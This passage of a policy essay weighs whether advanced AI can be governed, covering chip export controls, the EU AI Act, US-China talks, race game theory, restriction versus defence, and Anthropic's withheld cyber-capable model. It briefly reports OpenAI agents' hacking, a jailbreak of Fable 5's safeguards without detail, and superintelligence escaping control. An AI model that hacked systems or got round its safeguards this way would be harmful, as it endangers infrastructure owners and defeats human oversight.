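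A spoken promise can still influence behaviour, but neither side has a text to cite when they disagree about what counts as human involvement, and nobody has proposed a way to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe would expect an agreement on military AI to go little further than this, because inspectors would need access to weapons software.

Political will can change quickly. Trump went from resisting curbs on AI to agreeing on guardrails in two months, while the technology and the means of inspecting it stayed much the same. Optimists may also point out that the partial nuclear test ban, after years of talks, followed soon after the US-Soviet hotline was agreed in 1963.

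### An election and a lawsuit

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, especially on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

The news site Transformer was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judging that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. It considered strong legislation much more likely than before, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

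The election is evidence that political obstacles can weaken, but it has no bearing on whether a new law would work. A Congress that cares mostly about electricity bills may also do little about frontier models.

A week after the vote, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

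Anyone can file a lawsuit, so this one shows little so far. An order to stop development would be a major test of governability, because it would bind five of the largest American developers but no Chinese ones. A dismissal would mainly show that judges think legislators should decide. According to Johnson, California has separately sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer. That case may reveal more about what existing law covers, because courts are more used to deciding claims about harm that has already happened.

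### Unable or unwilling

Governments chose to drop or block most of the rules that disappeared in these years, and none of the examples here failed because people evaded them. Trump revoked the executive order, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the Commerce Department shelved the Diffusion Rule and suspended the affiliates rule. The department also lifted its June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, although the company had been able to comply.

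Other rules ran into trouble. Nvidia designed chips around the 2022 limits, Chinese companies rented chips they could not import, and smugglers moved an unknown number of chips. European standards bodies couldn't write specifications on time. These problems weakened or delayed the rules, but governments responded to most of them with new rules or deadlines rather than giving up, as the United States eventually did with its restrictions on encryption.

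*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The past three years neither confirm nor refute this, because no government has run such a system for long enough to test it.

It is also hard to separate inability to govern AI from unwillingness. Governments often drop rules because enforcing them would mean giving up too much, and how much they would give up depends partly on the technology. Allies objected to the Diffusion Rule because they wanted the chips, since AI is useful almost everywhere. If no government is ever willing to give up a technology's benefits, the fact that it could be governed in principle offers little reassurance.

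Changes of government can help distinguish political problems with a rule from deeper ones. The problem is political if one party drops the rule and the other restores it, and probably deeper if both abandon it after trying it. Biden and Trump each tightened chip controls on China at some point, but they disagreed about reporting rules and about how to treat allies. This suggests that the obstacle to federal reporting rules is political, and that a later administration could bring them back.

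### Which events tell the verdicts apart

| Event | Optimist's reading | Pessimist's reading | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and later summits | Rivals acknowledged the danger early | Nobody gave anything up | A summit that commits countries to something costly |
| US executive order and its repeal | One president's choice ended it, and another could restore it | Rules last only until the next election | Whether a reporting duty passed by Congress survives a change of party |
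| SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The idea survived a veto and spread | Only disclosure survived | A penalty for breaking a published framework |
| EU AI Act | The rules for frontier developers started on time | Regulators cannot keep up with the technology | Whether the Commission makes a developer change or withdraw a model |
| Diffusion Rule | Nobody tried it | Allies and industry will not accept global limits | Whether allies adopt similar controls themselves |
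| H20 and H200 decisions | Governments can start and stop sales at will | Commerce beats security, and China builds its own chips | China's position after several years of steady controls |
| Rule on rented chips | Regulators can close gaps | They close each gap years late | How much computing Chinese companies still rent abroad after February 2027 |
| US-China talks | Rivals are talking, and a crisis channel exists | The firmest promise is unwritten | A written definition of incidents, or advance notice of large training runs |
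| Midterms and lawsuit | Political will is growing | A veto or a judge can stop both | A federal law or court order that developers obey |

The summits, the state laws and the US-China channel are consistent with both the optimistic and the pessimistic verdict, because the participants gave up little. The election and the lawsuit could lead to evidence that favors one verdict over the other, but have not yet.

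Chip controls are better evidence for deciding between the optimistic and pessimistic verdicts. They have survived four years, a change of governing party and determined lobbying by one of the world's most valuable companies, which is hard to explain if governments will never accept a commercial loss for the sake of control. The H200 decision shows that their willingness to accept such losses has limits. But the government also extended its rules to rented computing just before a trade summit, which it probably would not have done if it weren't serious about the controls.

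The time the bureau took to close these loopholes supports the pessimists. It needed a year to restrict Nvidia's first redesigned chips and four years to restrict rentals. Such delays matter more for AI than they might for batteries or machine tools, because the price of using a given AI capability has been falling about 13-fold a year. A regulator can eventually stop every form of evasion and still be too slow to keep a particular capability scarce.

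Europe's experience supports the view that how governable AI is depends on what governments try to regulate. The Commission began regulating a few large developers on time, but the rules for high-risk uses were delayed by at least a year. This is only one law, and officials have not yet shown that they can enforce either set of rules.

The end of the executive order, the refusal to sign in Paris and the end of the Diffusion Rule all followed from the election of November 2024, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Counting them separately overstates the case that governments won't act, as an example with invented odds shows. Suppose someone gives equal odds to three views: that governments can and will govern AI, that they can't, and that they won't. Suppose also that the end of the executive order was twice as likely if the third view is right as under either of the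 others. The chance that governments won't act then rises from a third to a half. If this person treats the other two decisions as independent events with the same odds, it rises to 80%.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because officials seldom propose rules they expect to be unable to enforce, so the rules most likely to fail are never tried. The United States and the European Union have not tried to stop people from running models they have already downloaded, which is one reason so few AI rules have collapsed as encryption controls did.

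## Whether beliefs about governability fulfil themselves

It is hard to tell whether governments are unable or unwilling to govern AI, partly because one can lead to the other. If governments do not try because they expect to fail, pessimism about governing AI could help bring about the failure that pessimists predict. Optimism is also risky, because it may lead governments to think they have already done enough.

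### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is failing. They rush to withdraw their savings before others do, and the bank collapses within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in a new way that makes it true. The prophets then cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along. He also applied the idea to two countries that think war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "defensive" preparations with more of its own, until the expectation of war helps to cause one.

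Pessimism about governing advanced AI can fulfil itself only if it is false at the start. If nobody could govern advanced AI under any circumstances, pessimists would be right whatever anyone believed. The claim that pessimism fulfils itself therefore assumes that governments could succeed if enough of them expected to.

Merton also described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that the prediction fails.

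One of his examples suggests how to test such claims. White trade unionists excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. With unions and many other jobs closed to them, some Black workers took strikers' places. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking almost disappeared, which is good evidence that exclusion had caused it. The equivalent test for AI would be for governments to act as if control were possible and see whether they could achieve it. No government has run a demanding system of control for long, so the evidence so far is less direct.

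### How pessimism could prove itself right

Pessimism could probably do the most damage to verification. Scientists spent two decades developing methods that later helped to monitor a nuclear test ban. A government that expects no AI agreement is unlikely to pay for similar work. If a disaster then makes rivals willing to negotiate, they will have no way to check compliance with a limit on AI, and the pessimists will seem to have been right.

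Norms also depend on what people expect of one another. If every developer assumes that someone else will release a dangerous model anyway, holding one back looks like a pointless sacrifice. Writing in Asterisk, Robichaud quotes Sam Altman's 2019 paraphrase of Oppenheimer, "technology happens because it is possible", and offers the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a counterexample.

Finally, states may race because they expect their rivals to. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is currently racing the United States to build superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

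### Two games

Whether such expectations matter depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two rival states must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| A state's choice | If the other side restrains itself | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, in both games | 3 | 0 |
| Racing, in the first game | 2 | 1 |
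| Racing, in the second game | 4 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that one state assigns to the other restraining itself. Restraint is worth 3p on average. In the first game, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one half.

If both states put the chance at 60%, both hold back and get 3. Now suppose one state hears a false report that its rival is racing and lowers its estimate to 40%. It starts to race, and the rival notices and does the same. The report has then come true, as the rumour about Merton's bank did, and both states end up with 1.

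In the second game, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than restraint. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever it believes about the other, even though both would do better if both held back than if both raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If AI development is like this, changing people's expectations would not give either side a reason to hold back unless the payoffs also changed.

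Other cases fall between these two. If racing alone is worth 2.5, restraint is better only when p is above two thirds, and if it is worth 3 or more, restraint is never better, whatever a state believes about its rival. Good monitoring has the opposite effect and lets states cooperate with less trust. Suppose that in the first game early warning lets a state that restrains itself alone catch up in time, so that it gets 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then better whenever p is above one third.

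In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei say democracies must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do if the world is to become more democratic. Someone who would rather win such a race than see both sides hold back is in the second game. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is more like the first game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a race could lead to a war between great powers or to humans losing control of the technology, so states that want to survive should prefer joint restraint.

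Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each game applies. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both sides. The crucial variable is how bad that loss would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these ranges:

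| Assumptions | Both race | Expectations decide | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the benefit | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but who will win is less predictable | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

In the first row, a government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction will race regardless of what it expects its rival to do. A government that thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good will pause if it expects its rival to pause. States' beliefs about the danger therefore determine which game they are playing, and only in some of those games do their beliefs about the rival affect what they do.

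The model treats the choice as a single decision and gives both states the same view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues also say governments are taking the risk more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. But most of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, before Trump revoked the American reporting rule and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

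### Who says there is a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both race talk and an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

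Companies have often used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

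*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI race has led to the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that, because winning matters most, states should have as few rules as possible that might slow their own developers. It argues that such talk has also weakened regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to statements of principle.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Transformer, China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power to build either. The Transformer article's writer co-wrote a study of talk of an AI race with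 Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent.

The word "fiction" seems fair for a Chinese government crash programme, but too strong for the competition as a whole. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American companies are also racing one another, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that theirs is the real race to AGI.

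Gibbons notes that a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to this part of the nuclear analogy, and that the US government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. People who cite the Manhattan Project take a lesson about speed from nuclear history, rather than the lesson about control that others take from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

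The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for racing. It began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued.

### What people do when a rival takes risks

Laboratory games offer some evidence about how competitors react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, players could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of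 being the last.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of a player choosing unsafe development by about 80%. Players who were ahead also seemed to take fewer risks, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only in one of the two fullest versions.

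This is how people would behave in the first game, where the best choice depends on what the other side does. But the finding is exploratory, and the players were reacting to moves they had seen, not to talk about a race. Researchers could test whether the word "race" itself makes people less careful by describing the same choices neutrally to half the players. Even then, volunteers playing for small sums might behave quite differently from governments.

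Public opinion does not look like an obstacle to limits on AI, at least in the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. Neither result shows whether people think governments could enforce a limit.

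Support for international rules is less widespread. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Public pressure for an agreement on frontier AI would therefore be weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to such an agreement.

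### Whether the talk or the competition came first

Talk of an AI race might result from competition rather than cause it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves said in 2018 that it reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small number of researchers and countries announced ambitious goals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues that the potential money, power and control are so great that powerful actors will always be tempted to see AI as a race. If so, persuading people to stop using the word "race" would change very little.

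Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made a more general version of this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He proposed that economic and military competition pushes societies towards certain technologies, because societies that refuse them tend to lose out to those that adopt them. He also thought that people can have a lot of influence over how a particular technology develops, even if the broad direction over a century is hard to change. Arms control is usually about the next few years or decades, so it may succeed even if Dafoe is right about the long run.

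Recent American policy gives another reason to doubt that race talk has much effect of its own, because politicians seem to attach it to whatever policy they already favour. Biden's officials used the race with China to justify restricting chip exports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to justify selling American technology more widely. Biden's officials told reporters that every move they made on AI was meant to stop China from winning, yet they also required developers to report large training runs. Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he also agreed with Xi that some guardrails were needed.

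However, a speech that has little effect on American policy may have more effect on China's. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The remark suggests how one country's belief in a race could help make the race real, by making it harder to argue for safety rules in another country, though it doesn't prove that Chinese policy changed.

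### Forecasts that provoked action

Early forecasts that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread may be an example of Merton's suicidal prophecy. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union also expected a wave of new nuclear states, formed a tacit partnership to stop it, and began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965. The resulting treaty and the measures that followed may have made the forecasts wrong.

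The forecasts may also have been wrong from the start. If most governments would have decided against the bomb anyway, the alarm prevented little. The two explanations overlap, because American promises of protection and threats of sanctions could influence those decisions. Miller's work on sanctions suggests that outside pressure had some effect.

The effect of a pessimistic forecast may depend on whether people think they can change the outcome. Kennedy made his famous forecast while trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger and a remedy to offer. A prediction that AI will spread whatever anyone does includes no remedy. A warning that it will spread unless governments agree on limits this decade could be just as alarming, but would give them a reason to act.

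### When confidence is the mistake

Success can also make people careless. Rendall and colleagues argue that because there has been no nuclear war, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail eventually. Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence that deterrence is reliable than it seems, because even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would be a 45% chance of avoiding one for that long. Rendall and colleagues expect similar complacency if developers appear to have made advanced AI safe.

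Governments have been overconfident about controls before. General Groves expected the American nuclear monopoly to last twenty years, and inspections of declared sites in Iraq missed a secret weapons programme. A register of AI chips could be similarly falsely reassuring if it recorded every legal sale but missed smuggled chips, or did not show who was renting the legally sold ones.

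## Choosing between restriction and defence

The two verdicts usually lead to different policies. Optimists tend to favour restriction, which limits who can build, obtain or use a technology. They would track chips, require permission for the largest training runs or keep dangerous models away from the public. Pessimists tend to favour defence, which means accepting that a technology will spread and reducing the harm it can do. They would rather patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare for emergencies and make people liable for the damage they cause.

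A verdict on whether advanced AI can be governed does not settle the choice between restriction and defence. A pessimist can reasonably support a restriction that will probably fail if it imposes little burden and gives people useful time to prepare, while an optimist has reason to invest in defence in case the restriction fails.

### The case for restriction

One of the best-known arguments for restriction comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Because terrorists are less predictable than great powers, the paper proposes limiting their access to advanced AI.

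The first restriction is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and officials would visit sites to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also time signals from known landmarks to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable itself if it were in the wrong country. The second is to protect the weights of the most capable models from hackers and disloyal employees. The third is to have AI companies detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

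The argument rests on the claim that AI often helps attackers more than defenders. Power grids and water systems may run flawed software for years because operators can't interrupt service to install updates, or because the supplier has gone out of business. An engineered virus would multiply while researchers were still looking for a treatment. Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They regard cases in which the harm stays local as debatable.

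Figures on patching support their best objection to defence. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), the median time companies took to fix critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios of an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. This compares one fast attacker with a typical company, but an attacker needs to find only one company that is slow to patch.

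### The case for defence

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a request to a model usually doesn't show whether it is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email might be a marketer or a fraudster, and telling them apart would require knowing the rest of the fraudster's plan. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would check who is buying dangerous materials and equipment, which is also a restriction, but on physical goods that are harder to copy than a model.

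Their best objection to restriction is that it is brittle. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will share the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. A leak or a cheaper training method could also suddenly end the restriction. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks" if nobody has prepared.

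That essay also cites the precedent of programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of security work. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites.

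They also admit that governments are bad at building defences. Restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president, whereas defence needs new laws, money and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and utilities. This is a serious problem for their position. Helping hospitals update their software would work better than restricting models, but the American government may be too disorganised to do it.

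Others combine the two approaches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defensive measures by when they take effect. To protect itself against criminals who use AI to trick staff into giving away passwords, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. It could train staff to recognise fake messages and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that an attempt is less likely to succeed. It could also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief learns less. For an attack on a power grid, the equivalent of the last step would be to install backup generators in hospitals and practise restarting the grid.

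Penalties and liability work mostly at the first stage, by discouraging people from causing harm. They are weaker against someone who does not expect to be caught, and courts may struggle to establish what part an AI system played.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Governments could lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or delaying its release. She therefore supports modest restrictions but opposes any attempt to keep a capability scarce permanently. When she presses people who call for non-proliferation, she finds that many want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

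Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which seems to vary by domain. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is fairly resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The two groups disagree more about biology, where defenders cannot protect everyone by sending out a patch.

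### When restriction is worth its cost

Suppose that a restriction costs 3, in lost trade, research and freedom, and prevents harm worth 10 if it works. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the chance that it works, its average value is

10p − 3

This is positive whenever p is above 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 35% expects a net gain of 0.5, and someone who puts it at 60% expects a gain of 3. Both should support the restriction, even though they might disagree about whether AI is governable. If the restriction's downside were 5, it would need a chance of success above 50%, and only the second person should support it.

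Suppose governments can also spend 2 on defence. A successful restriction permanently blocks the capability, while a failed one only delays it. Without a restriction, the capability arrives before defenders are ready, and they avert 3 of the 10 in harm. If a failed restriction gives them more time, they avert 7.

A failed restriction might also leave defenders worse off, by keeping the best tools from them or persuading governments that they don't need to prepare. Limits on encryption exports similarly weakened the security of ordinary internet users. Suppose that defenders avert only 1 in this case.

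| Policy | Average value | If p is 10% | If p is 35% | If p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction alone | 10p − 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Defence alone | 3 − 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, if the delay helps defenders | 10p + 7(1 − p) − 5 | 2.3 | 3.05 | 3.8 |
| Both, if restriction weakens defenders | 10p + 1(1 − p) − 5 | −3.1 | −0.85 | 1.4 |

If the delay helps defenders, all three people should choose both policies. Even someone certain that the restriction will fail should want it, because the delay lets defenders avert another 4 in harm for a loss of only 3.

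If restriction weakens defenders, the person who gives it a 35% chance of working should choose defence alone, and the person who gives it 60% should choose restriction alone. They now disagree about policy, although neither has changed their estimate. For the person at 35%, adding a restriction to defence is worthwhile only if defenders can avert more than about 3.8 in harm after the restriction fails, compared with the 3 they would avert if there had been no restriction. How defenders use the delay can therefore matter as much as the chance that the restriction holds.

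Kapoor and Narayanan distrust calculations like this. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and lost freedom is hard to quantify. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

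They are right that nobody should trust a precise probability, but the calculation only requires judging whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Their own test also gives a sensible result here, because a policy of defence alone is the only one in the table whose value does not depend on p.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to Toner's strategy. In the company's own tests, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that one flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a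 programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explained that the company thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Patching was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

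The company added about 150 organisations on 2 June, including some in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains that selected defenders received Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards in some areas. The company had thus moved from restricting the whole model to restricting particular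 uses of it.

This second kind of restriction depends on safeguards that someone will probably defeat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but that it expected someone to find one eventually. It relied on making such methods resource-intensive and on watching for people who used them.

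The American government was less patient and imposed an export order against foreign users of both models from 12 to 30 June, apparently in response to a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

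During those 18 days, a restriction aimed at attackers also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. The damage was probably limited, because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. But the episode is a real example of the last row in the table, and if the order had lasted longer, defenders could have lost much of the time that Glasswing was meant to give them.

The programme looks more successful when measured by flaws found than by flaws fixed. By October it had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A month later, a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reported that Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September,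 Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the record.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The low number of fixes therefore suggests that the delay helped companies with their own engineers much more than it helped volunteers, but it does not show that the whole programme failed. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience with a separate product, where business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

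A list of unrepaired flaws protects no one and would be dangerous if it leaked. To make the next delay more useful, Anthropic or a government would probably do better to pay people to check and repair open-source software than to find another 10,000 flaws.

### Removing knowledge from open-weight models

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it kept the weights. A company that publishes its weights has to build any restriction into the model itself, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data.

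Removing material about hacking from a model's training data may not reduce its hacking ability much, because much of the skill is probably ordinary programming. As an invented example, suppose a developer's old model scores 40% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 70% with the material removed instead of 80%. The developer has given up only a quarter of the gain, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Removing enough material to bring the score back to 40% might also ruin the model for programmers.

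Removing the knowledge would achieve more than the score suggests if the tasks the model can no longer do are the most dangerous ones, but an overall percentage cannot show whether they are. The test would be more informative if the developer reported which kinds of attack had become harder and how much training it took to restore the lost abilities. Anyone with the weights can try to teach the model what the developer left out, although Bernardi and colleagues consider the removal of knowledge harder to undo than many other safeguards.

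They also warn that removing knowledge blocks good uses. A model that knows less about viruses is less helpful to terrorists, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same complaint about software, since a model that cannot find flaws cannot help the people repairing them, while determined attackers can train their own models. A small cut would probably do little harm to defenders, for the same reason it would do little to stop attackers.

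### Harms that cannot be reversed

Defence works best when people can recover from an attack and learn from it. A bank can refund stolen money and fix the flaw the thief used. A new pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, and defenders would get no second attempt. In such cases restriction can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If a restriction does 3 units of harm and would prevent 100 if it succeeded, it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 3%.

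The same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough. Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about probabilities are most convincing here. Besides a large estimate of the harm, advocates of restriction need evidence that the harm is possible and that the restriction would reduce it.

The hardest case is a superintelligent AI system that people cannot control. Toner says her argument for adaptation covers people who misuse AI but not this danger, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the danger speculative, meaning that further research might show there was never any risk. They recommend wide access to AI, including open models, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would be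 difficult after years of open releases.

Defence can also fail because it is slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even after these were widely understood. Toner worries that several new threats might arrive within a few years, during economic and political turmoil, and is pessimistic about the world's chances if they do.

### Capabilities that are already public

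Restriction does little once a capability has spread. Rules on future releases do not affect models that people have already downloaded, and someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes those models much better at hacking. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber skills, so governments have to plan for this even if they restrict every frontier model. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Google's analysts were highly confident that criminals or spies had already used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in two-factor authentication. The newsletter calls this the first documented case of its kind.

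For these capabilities, governments have to rely on defence, penalties and rules about behaviour, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends models that learn what normal activity looks like, so they can quickly flag a fraudulent payment or a suspicious DNA design. These systems would also be useful against human attackers, so they would be worth building even if the threat from AI turns out to be smaller than expected.

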